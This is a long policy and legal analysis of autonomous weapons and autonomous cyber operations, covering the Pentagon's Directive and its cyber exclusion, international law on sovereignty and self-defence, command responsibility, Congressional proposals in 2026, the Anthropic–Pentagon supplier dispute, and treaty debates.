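The Department of Defense has excluded cyberspace capabilities from the Directive since 2012, and the Congressional Research Service lists the exclusion as still in force in 2026. Vignard, citing people familiar with the drafting, writes that officials left cyber operations out because they urgently needed a policy on robotic weapons and working out the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed it. When the department revised the text in January 2023, an official told reporters that other policies covered cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

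Urgency justified the exclusion in 2012, but it can't explain why the exclusion was still there eleven years later. The fact that most cyber operations kill nobody can't explain it either, because the Directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force by other weapons. It excludes a program that switches off a radar through a network but covers an autonomous drone that jams the same radar, although the drone may qualify for a shorter approval route.

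In a 2016 article cited by Undark, the law professor Kenneth Anderson asked why there was no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign to match the one against killer robots, given that cyber weapons are cheap, can copy themselves and might do more damage. Paul Scharre told Undark that autonomy in cyberspace was harder to grapple with than autonomy in physical weapons and "also more urgent". Alexander Kott, then a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, was unsure whether cyber-defence software fell under the Pentagon's policy, but thought it probably should if the software's errors could have threatening consequences. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended a separate policy on AI in cyber operations.

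Narrowing the exclusion would be better than deleting it. The Directive would then cover software only if it is meant to cause effects outside the department's own networks. If the exclusion were deleted, a broad reading could require three senior officials to approve a firewall. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires an updated Directive and yearly reviews, which gives officials a regular opportunity to make this change.

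In the United States, the president decides who may approve military cyber operations. A classified 2018 memorandum, NSPM-13, reportedly let the president delegate more of these decisions to the defence secretary. Under a 2017 statute, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours of the military using a cyber capability as a weapon, and must send them the combined results of legal reviews of such capabilities every quarter.

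*DoW Instruction 3600.03 Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which took effect on 15 July, sets rules for testing cyber weapons at the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. It requires testers to evaluate the weapons before operational use and give commanders a "consistent measurable degree of confidence" that the weapons work as designed. In an emergency, a combatant commander, who runs all American forces in a region or for a function, may waive some of the tests but not all. The head of US Cyber Command decides on waivers for operations under that command's authority. The instruction does not change the NSA's power to test its own signals intelligence tools.

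These are serious rules for testing whether a tool works, but neither the notification statute nor the instruction's policy section requires a level of human judgment like the Directive's. A tester could correctly certify that a program hits back at every attacker within four seconds without considering whether the program should do so.

In August 2026 the White House authorised private companies to take part in government-directed offensive cyber operations against transnational groups. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. According to *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies must be vetted and may act only against foreign criminal groups, not hackers directed by a state. That distinction depends on knowing who the hackers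 work for, which investigators often cannot establish.

In September, officials previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). Bearman (2026) argues in *AI-Cyber Operations* that government and industry must create safeguards if the United States is to lead in such operations. A sensible first safeguard would be a published limit on what AI software may do outside American networks without a person's approval.

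### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Most state cyber operations happen in peacetime, so the rules on relations between states matter at least as much as the laws of war. Haataja applies four of these rules to autonomous software and asks whether a state can break them by accident.

| Rule | What it forbids or allows | Can an unintended effect breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Forbids certain effects on another state's territory without its consent | Yes, on the view that sovereignty is a binding rule |
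| Non-intervention | Forbids coercing a state over matters it may decide freely | No, because coercion requires intent |
| Prohibition of force | Forbids effects comparable in scale to those of physical force | Yes |
| Self-defence | Allows necessary and proportionate force against an armed attack | It is an exception rather than a prohibition, but a response that goes too far loses its protection |

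States disagree most about sovereignty. The positions of France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates their sovereignty. New Zealand holds that not every intrusion does. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, so in its view an operation is unlawful only if it amounts to force or intervention. An escaped copy of Stuxnet that sat inactive in a foreign computer would therefore have violated sovereignty under the French view, but not under New Zealand's or Britain's.

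Lawyers generally regard Stuxnet's damage at Natanz as a use of force, and also as an unlawful intervention because its makers meant to stop Iran from running its own enrichment programme. If an escaped copy had also destroyed centrifuges in a third country, that would have been a use of force against that country even though nobody intended the damage. It would not have been an intervention, since nobody was trying to coerce that country.

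Haataja then imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that receives only a goal and works out how to achieve it. The legal result is the same, because legality depends on the effects, not the technique, but the chance of an unforeseen effect changes. Strict rules on unintended effects therefore suit autonomous software well, since a government can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee what its program would do. These rules are hard to enforce, however, because the victim must first show which government released the program.

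The same reasoning is less conclusive for NotPetya's effects in the United States. If Russia was responsible but was targeting Ukraine, the harm to the Pennsylvania health system was not an intervention in American affairs, though it may have violated American sovereignty. It is doubtful whether the harm was a use of force, because the computers stopped working but there was no obvious physical destruction.

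The 2025 espionage campaign was the most thoroughly automated of the four cases, but it is the hardest to condemn under these rules because states generally treat cyber espionage with little or no other effect as lawful. France takes a stricter position.

Self-defence is the hardest rule to automate. Haataja imagines a system called Chaos that protects a country's networks, traces attackers and disables their computers. To act lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that a particular state was responsible, that the damage was grave enough to be an "armed attack", that blocking the traffic or talking to that state would not be enough, and that its own response was proportionate. An engineer could program some of this, such as a threshold for physical damage. But the decision to treat an incident as an armed attack is partly political, and Haataja concludes that the political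 part cannot be coded.

Some governments also claim a right to act just before an attack. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, gave the example of a cyberattack launched "in a split second" that could kill many people. If Chaos has found the hostile program in a dam's control system and can delete it, using force abroad is not necessary, even though the speed of such an attack seems to support automation.

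Haataja concludes that automatic defence carries more legal risk than automatic offence. People usually design an offensive program for one operation against a network they have studied, while a counter-attacking system must respond to whoever attacks. This argument is persuasive for programs like Stuxnet, but less so for AI agents that find their own route to a goal, which Haataja accepts are less predictable.

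### When an operation counts as an attack

During an armed conflict, most of the detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", which the First Additional Protocol defines as acts of violence. A cyber operation that causes a dam to flood a valley clearly qualifies. States disagree about operations that only stop a system from working. France counts an operation as an attack if the system no longer provides its service, even temporarily. Israel requires physical damage. The ICRC considers disabling a computer or network an attack, whether by physical or cyber means.

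Suppose a program freezes a city's payment system for a week. France holds that the attackers had to treat the operation like a bombing and weigh the expected civilian harm. Israel holds that these rules on attacks do not apply, although forces must still take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. Hospitals and other medical services have special protection, whether or not the interference counts as an attack.

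The definition also affects weapon reviews. On one common reading, a state party to the Protocol must review a cyber tool as a weapon only if the tool is intended or reasonably likely to carry out attacks. A program that merely freezes payments might therefore need review in one country but not in another.

The law of armed conflict treats unforeseen effects differently from the prohibition of force. Lawyers usually ask what harm the attackers could reasonably expect, so an accident that no careful planner would have predicted is not necessarily a violation. But a planner who releases code that copies itself without limit can hardly call its spread unforeseeable. Some lawyers think Stuxnet would have met the rules of distinction and proportionality if it had been used in an armed conflict, because it damaged only equipment its makers had selected. NotPetya, which wrecked whatever it reached,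 would almost certainly have violated them.

### Holding a commander responsible for software

When a munition hits a bus, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anybody intended it, and they would have the same difficulty with a cyber weapon. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) suggest treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. The commander could then be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or stop what the weapon did, as with a soldier. They argue that a commander directs, supervises, corrects and withdraws such a weapon within an organised system of command, but does so by technical means instead of orders and discipline.

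They go through the tests in the statute of the International Criminal Court one by one:

- *Effective control.* The commander has it if there is a working way to supervise the weapon, change its instructions and switch it off. It is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast to follow or enters a closed network like the one at Natanz. A weapon that pursues a goal outside its commander's framework altogether is not under effective control.
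- *Knowledge.* The commander must have known of the crime, or should have known. A report from the weapon that it has selected a civilian network is enough, but a flood of unreadable data is not. Ignorance of technology is no excuse, and neither is ignoring published reports of a defect.
- *Failure to act.* The commander must take reasonable steps, such as testing the weapon, limiting where and how long it operates, correcting faults and withdrawing it if necessary. If it is loose in an enemy's closed network, the commander might even have to warn the enemy.

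The statute also seems to require that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Buchan and Tsagourias think this requirement is met if, for example, a commander found a fault in the code and did not correct it. A new commander who discovers that a predecessor planted a program that will cause a crime must try to stop it. Programmers inside the chain of command usually help the commander keep control. A programmer outside it could share responsibility in rare cases, but under this doctrine the manufacturer could not.

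The hardest problem with applying command responsibility is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, and software lacks the mental state that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the wrongful act is enough. If a soldier kills civilians but is not guilty because of a severe mental illness, the commander who failed to prevent the killings can still be responsible.

This proposal is ingenious, but a court might well reject it. The statute requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, and the proposal rests on an analogy between a program and a soldier. It also works worst for highly autonomous weapons, because the less a commander can supervise or predict a weapon, the harder it is to prove control and knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge this difficulty and add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon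 where it could not be controlled, reliably predicted or tested. That seems right, though it places the fault in the decision to launch, where it would lie even if the weapon were not treated as a subordinate. Their list of duties is more useful than their theory, because an army can write those duties into its orders now.

### What states have agreed at the United Nations

Russia sponsored the first UN resolution on information security in 1998, long before the talks on autonomous weapons began. As Vignard describes, the two subjects then went to separate groups with different diplomats. The Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons admitted campaigners and outside experts. The early cyber groups, which had 15 to 25 member states, met in private and did not discuss meaningful human control or weapon reviews.

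States have agreed that international law applies to their cyber activities. In 2015 one of the expert groups also adopted eleven voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then called on all states to follow. None of them mentions autonomy or requires a person to approve anything. Four of them matter for automatic systems all the same:

- States should consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to attribute. A system that retaliates in seconds can hardly do this.
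- States should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The owner of a hijacked server, and the government of that country, may know nothing about it.
- States should not conduct unlawful operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The word "intentionally" is a poor fit for code that spreads further than its makers meant it to.
- States should respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.

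Delegates noticed the gap. In a January 2020 letter cited by Haataja, the chair of a later UN working group recorded that increasingly autonomous cyber operations could reduce predictability and become a source of "anxiety and mistrust". In July 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, which would be a natural place to discuss a twelfth norm. The norm could be that no state should let software cause disruption in another state's networks unless a person has approved that particular action.

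### Control that varies with context

One proposal takes the idea of context-appropriate control from the Geneva talks and makes the human role depend on the software, the operation and the network it enters. Demanding the same human control over every program would be pointless, since no one can approve each decision a firewall makes.

A program with fixed instructions needs less supervision than one that learns, and a program on an isolated network that rarely changes needs less than one on the open internet. A planned attack on a confirmed military target also needs less supervision than an unplanned reaction to an intruder, which a person should control throughout. On this view, a cyber attack could run without live supervision only if the target had been confirmed in advance and was isolated from civilian systems, and if the program was predictable and would stop in uncertain situations.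 Such cases are uncommon because civilians and armed forces share most networks.

Commanders can partly control an autonomous cyber weapon by setting limits in advance, as they do with munitions. They can restrict the program to a list of confirmed systems, have it erase itself after a set time, and cap or forbid copying. Haataja recommends limits on time and spread even where the law is unclear. But one limit can fail while another works. Stuxnet spread beyond Iran, although its limit on damage worked outside the country.

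For an MIT thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, Wettstein (2025) built three interfaces for autonomous cyber systems in a simulator. In the first, the operator approved actions; in the second, the operator supervised; and in the third, the system ran alone. The work shows that engineers can make the human role a setting rather than a fixed property of the software, but it does not show that a tired operator would use the controls well.

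The most useful dividing line is the edge of one's own network. Software could block, isolate and repair by itself within that network. It might also trace an attack automatically beyond it, but a person would have to approve anything that disrupts another computer, and a more senior person would have to approve anything that destroys data or spreads. There is usually time for these decisions even when an attack moves fast, because defenders can often block the traffic or disconnect the affected machine in a fraction of a second without touching anybody else's property. They may lose service for a while as a result. Speed is a better argument for letting a ship's gun fire automatically, because the crew has few other ways to stop a missile.

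### A hospital and an innocent third party's server

In a hypothetical case, a flood of internet traffic cuts a hospital off from its patient records at 02:00. The national defence system traces the traffic to a server in a neighbouring country. The server belongs to an accounting firm that does not know intruders have taken it over from somewhere else. Is the defence system permitted to disable the server, which it could do in four seconds?

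Blocking the traffic at home is lawful, and so is asking the hospital's internet provider to filter it. Few states would object to tracing it. Disabling the server, however, causes an effect in the neighbouring country, which would breach sovereignty on the French view and might on New Zealand's. Disabling it would probably not be a use of force unless the server also controlled something physical.

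The government then needs a justification. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and a few hours without records is unlikely to count as one, though deaths in the intensive care unit might change that. International law also allows *countermeasures*, acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. But the neighbouring country has done nothing wrong unless it knew about the hijacked server and failed to act.

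The best remaining argument is *necessity*. A state may sometimes break an obligation, even to an innocent country, if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of that country. A hospital's ability to treat patients could well qualify as an essential interest. It is harder to show that there was no other way to protect it. At four seconds past two, the system cannot determine whether filtering will work, because nobody has tried it. If the hospital can manage on paper for half an hour, a duty officer has time to call the internet provider and the neighbouring country's cyber-security agency.

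If by 02:25 the filters have failed, the neighbouring agency has not answered and doctors say that patients are in danger, the officer has a reasonable case for temporarily disabling the server, but should first find out what else runs on it. If the automatic system disabled 200 foreign servers a year, and one in a hundred supported something vital, such as a clinic, it would shut down about two vital services a year for people who had attacked nobody.

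An attacker who knew about the automatic response could make this much worse. The attacker could hijack a server at a second hospital and use it to attack the first, causing the defence system to shut down the second hospital's server. This is close to the accident that Snowden feared, except that the attacker would cause it deliberately.

So the system should block automatically and leave the disabling to a person. Governments that want a faster response could agree to one in advance. Two neighbours might let each other's defence systems suspend a hijacked server for fifteen minutes, provided that it is not on a list of vital services and the other side is notified immediately. Consent would remove the breach of sovereignty, but the accounting firm would still lose fifteen minutes of work through no fault of its own, so the agreement should say who compensates it.

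## Who authorises autonomy within a state

Most limits on autonomous weapons and software come from a state's own orders, because agreements between neighbouring states to suspend each other's hijacked servers hardly exist yet. The United States has published more of its procedure than any other large military power. Four senior Pentagon officials approve or reject most autonomous weapons, and a fifth can exempt a weapon from their review.

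### A weapon's route through the Pentagon

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches 50 square kilometres for enemy troop carriers and dives onto any it finds. Somebody must first decide whether it needs senior review. The Directive exempts weapons that operate only semi-autonomously, the supervised defences described earlier, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a drone that jams radars. A weapon covered by an earlier approval also doesn't need a new one. A programme's staff are supposed to record their reasons for relying on an exemption, and a working group of Pentagon officials can advise in doubtful cases.

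The army's munition fits none of the exemptions, so officials must approve it twice. The first approval comes before formal development, when engineers have only a preliminary design. The second comes before the weapon is put into operational use (fielding). The US Department of Defense tells the officials what to verify each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
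| Human judgment | The design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Risk to others | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
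| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

All three officials must agree at each stage, so any one of them can stop the munition. However, they all work for the department that wants it, and only government employees may sit on the working group that advises them.

Tests between the two approvals must show that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods to defeat it. For the munition, testers would set out decoys, camouflage the carriers, jam the signals and check whether it ever attacks a bus. They must also look for behaviour that nobody designed. If the munition cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must test it again to make sure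 they have not weakened a critical safety feature.

The Directive makes the research office responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but gives no figures for them. Its glossary calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". That qualification is reasonable, since a munition that never fires would be safe but useless. The three officials must therefore decide how many wrongly struck vehicles are acceptable, and they do not have to publish their decision.

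Approval covers only the weapon as examined. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. If the army later wants the munition to hunt supply lorries, or to fly over a city when its approval assumed open country, it will probably need both approvals again. The text does not define "substantially", so a programme manager with a deadline will be tempted to call a new target-recognition model an update to avoid another review.

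In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The weapon can then go to soldiers without the approval of the three senior officials. It must still be tested and reviewed for legality, and it must allow for human judgment, because those duties also appear in parts of the Directive that the waiver does not cover.

Congress has gradually demanded more information about this. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that the department must now tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. A munition could still be in combat for a month before any legislator hears of it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department need not send a second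 notice if it extends a six-month waiver to three years. They would require one, which seems an easy change to make.

The public learns much less. DefenseScoop describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive and to which weapons. Outsiders can therefore judge the design of the procedure but not its results, such as how many weapons it has rejected, if any.

### The missing human in the loop

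Once the officials have approved the munition, a crew may launch it and let it choose among the troop carriers, because the Directive does not require a person to authorise each engagement, as Allen pointed out. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that people must instead be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

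The defence official who told NOTUS otherwise in June 2026 spoke of a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Most people who hear that phrase will picture an officer looking at a target and approving an attack. The statement would be true if the launch counted as the critical decision, but by that standard a land mine also has a human in the loop, because somebody buried it.

The official added that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This statement is accurate and more useful than the first claim, but it cannot replace it, because it would also be true of a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

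In the debate about rewriting the Directive, anyone who wrongly believes that the 2023 text guarantees human approval will think that keeping it is enough to prevent machines from choosing whom to kill.

### Orders from above in 2026

On 9 January Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the military to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. In a memorandum of the same date, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software for ordering spare parts, but for a weapon it depends on what happens when the software is wrong, which a general rule cannot settle in advance.

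NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the rewrite of the Directive, followed on 5 June. The White House did not tell the Pentagon which approvals to keep or drop. The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, parts of which could support looser rules and parts stricter ones. One passage calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify removing one of the two senior reviews. Another requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this requirement would be stricter than the 2023 Directive, because a crew cannot correct an AI-guided munition it cannot recall.

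Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks, and asked how a new text would prevent weapons from killing American troops by mistake. His most original argument was that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there.

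Gallego offered no evidence that any enemy was planning this, and asked whether the department had looked into it. The incentive is still real, and the argument should appeal to officers who are unmoved by campaigners. He also asked whether allies were told when autonomous weapons were stationed in their territory or passing through it, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on such weapons, had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* published the questions, and when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not received a reply.

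The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No rewritten Directive appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what the Pentagon has changed or whether it has finished the rewrite. The defence committees may know more, because the department must brief them within 30 days of any change. Until a new text is published, outsiders can assess a weapon only against the 2023 version.

### A command for autonomous warfare

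The Pentagon has been quicker to reorganise the people who buy and use these weapons. In early July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he went much further and announced a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services.

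Vincent (2026) obtained the Pentagon's timetable for the command, dated 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in basic operation by 1 October. It meant to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. A new command of this kind needs a law, but the officials in charge wrote that without one the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress could therefore vote on a command that already exists in most respects.

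The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons rapidly, with industry's help. The wording that Vincent quotes covers production, adaptation and cost, but not review. This omission may be harmless, since the command would still have to obtain the approvals in the Directive.

It does create a practical problem for whoever rewrites the Directive. The present text makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons properly. Ordinary combatant commanders are responsible only for using the weapons as approved. The command Hegseth wants, with "service-like authorities", would do both, so the new text ought to name it and specify who checks its tests.

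Senators had proposed a similar command in June. A committee staff member quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said warfare was changing so fast that "some measure of centralization" was needed, and a colleague added that the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy. Centralising is attractive when each service is buying its own incompatible drones, but a commander judged on how many drones reach the troops by October should not decide whether those drones have passed their tests.

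### What Congress proposed

The annual defence bill is one of the few that Congress nearly always passes, so legislators use it to control the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a detailed framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft. Most of it came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The framework keeps the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, but Liang reports that it also lists what a system must provide:

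- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control;
- enough data for the people in charge to monitor it;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

These conditions go well beyond the Directive. The army's munition could pass the present senior review even if nobody could recall it, as long as its time and area limits were tight enough. It would seem to fail the first item on the Senate's list, although a manufacturer might argue that a self-destruct timer counts as a way to terminate. Lawyers would also have to settle whether supervision must last for the whole flight. The requirement for records would be difficult to meet too, because a munition that explodes on its target destroys whatever it has stored.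 It would have to transmit the record before impact, which it could not do if it were jammed.

The committee also wanted a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most valuable part of the framework. Wrongful strikes are rare enough that a pattern might take years to emerge within a single programme, whereas near misses are more common and don't involve deaths. The repository would work only if crews reported honestly, so commanders would have to avoid punishing officers who admit to near misses.

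The framework would write the existing review process into law and require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the department's own budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The legal duty to test would achieve little if the office lacked the staff to carry it out.

The committee's bill would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so the bill would not remove Kimball's worry about a president who depends on software for the options.

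Some accounts made the bill sound stronger than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft "essentially bans" using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording would write the existing American standard into law, and the Pentagon has always held that autonomous weapons can meet that standard. Liang describes the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

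The draft also included large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the Directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that Kelly's amendment would in effect override the president's order by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain". The amendment would make the rules harder to relax, because the defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. But if the Directive's standard already allows people to leave the last steps of an attack to a machine, putting that standard into law would not bring them back, although the list of conditions might.

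The House's version required less. It gave the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy, four times as long as the president had allowed, and left most of the content to the department. It did require procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a bad strike, because responsibility would already be assigned, but the Senate's conditions would do more to prevent such a strike.

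Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, thought the existing text was adaptable enough and was not especially worried about an update. But he saw a chance for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest an approach that could reconcile these views, in which detailed rules expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. They also warn that the Senate's draft did not address the deputy secretary's power to grant waivers, so it was unclear whether that power would survive.

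On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its June draft and the bill that the House had passed on 22 July. The committee's leaders did not announce which rules on autonomous weapons had survived. The opening parts of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships, but these sections do not cover who may approve a weapon. The negotiators published the text as a bill, so none of the June framework was binding until the bill became law.

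### Whether a supplier may set limits

The Directive assumes that the government decides what a weapon may do and the manufacturer builds it. Anthropic challenged that assumption by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Liang described the government's response, which included the supply-chain designation, as "unprecedented" treatment of a prominent American technology company.

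The Pentagon's main argument was that officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which makes the law, whereas nobody elected the managers of a software company. It said that if each supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander would have to remember which restrictions applied to each model, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Officials also feared that a company that disapproved of an operation might interfere with its model while soldiers were relying on it. Anthropic told the court that it could not do this once its model was running on the military's classified networks.

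Anthropic based its argument about weapons on Amodei's claim that current models were not reliable enough, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about where a product fails. The company also said the government could end the contract and buy from another supplier.

The demand for "any lawful use" gives less protection than it seems to, because no American law forbids autonomous weapons in general. Under a promise to use a model only lawfully, its use in such weapons would depend on the Directive, which the department can rewrite or waive. The company's condition was stricter than the state's, so agreeing to obey the law could not settle the matter.

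The effect of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed at the height of the dispute, depends heavily on its wording. According to the passages the company published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood, so later changes to them would not loosen the restriction. But the 2023 Directive does not require human control for each engagement, so the clause may prohibit very little.

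A supplier can limit the use of its product in several ways, some easier to defend than others. Declining to sell is ordinary commerce. Keeping a switch that can turn off a model during an operation is very hard to defend, and NSPM-11 rightly tries to prevent it. Contract conditions fall between the two, because the government can read them before it signs and an officer can plan around them. The best argument against them is that only a few companies make frontier models, so if all of them insisted on the same condition, they would in practice be making national policy.

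The courts considered the narrower question of whether the government could lawfully treat a supplier that refused its terms as a security risk. Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The first covers the department's own purchases for national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under it, along with the president's order, before a federal judge in San Francisco. The second covers supply chains across the federal government, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the appeals court in Washington. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, a term that fits poorly with an American company in a contract dispute, while the second refers to "any person".

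In March the San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the measures, finding it likely that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public. But in April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. The later rulings split the same way, with one for Anthropic in August and an appeals ruling for the Pentagon in September. These came in separate cases, so the September ruling did not simply reverse the August one.

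Neither outcome gives suppliers a right to have their conditions accepted, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. In NSPM-11, the White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policy, including where they work as subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year if they need the product. A company that keeps a condition like Anthropic's must now expect to lose federal business even if no one calls it a security risk.

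### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain comes closest to the American model of published rules. A 2024 directive on dependable AI requires each major part of the Ministry of Defence to appoint a senior officer responsible for it. The ministry's 2022 policy statement did not rule out AI in weapons, but opposed weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British policy therefore rejects a category of weapon outright, which the American Directive does not do. But it is no clearer than the Directive about what counts as involvement, and ministers declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. An army that wanted the troop-carrier munition could argue that choosing the area and the time was enough involvement.

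China has told the United Nations that weapons should remain under human control. But it wrote its UN papers for other governments, and the papers do not specify which Chinese official must approve a weapon or what tests the weapon must pass first.

Russia has argued in Geneva that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and Israel, like the United States, prefers to speak of human judgment. Neither Russia nor Israel appears to have published a procedure comparable to the Directive. Their officers may well follow a similar procedure before fielding a new munition, but outsiders cannot see who signs the approval or what that person must verify. Outsiders can see both for the United States, but not how often anyone has refused to sign.

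## International prohibitions and limits

A government can change its own rules on autonomous weapons, as the United States set out to do in June 2026. An international agreement would make that harder, at least for the states that joined it. After more than ten years of talks, some states think the existing laws of war are enough, some would add voluntary norms, and many want a binding treaty.

### Existing law, voluntary norms or a treaty

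Russia argues most firmly that existing law is enough. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there was no convincing argument for extra restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons had big humanitarian advantages.

There is a good case for relying on existing law instead of a new treaty. The laws of war already bind states that would never sign a new treaty, and they cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. Treaty drafters would have to guess what future weapons will be like, and if they guessed badly they might forbid one that kills fewer civilians than the alternatives. But states disagree about what existing law requires of the people who launch an autonomous weapon, so saying that the law is sufficient leaves open what those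 people must do.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Armed forces can agree on practical matters such as testing and training without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, and can revise what they agreed when the technology changes. A state that refuses to bind itself may still adopt good practice, but it can stop at any time, and nobody can enforce its commitments.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have together led the push for a binding treaty. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that without legal clarity, "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A treaty would also last longer than a policy. A state leaving the Weapons Convention must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

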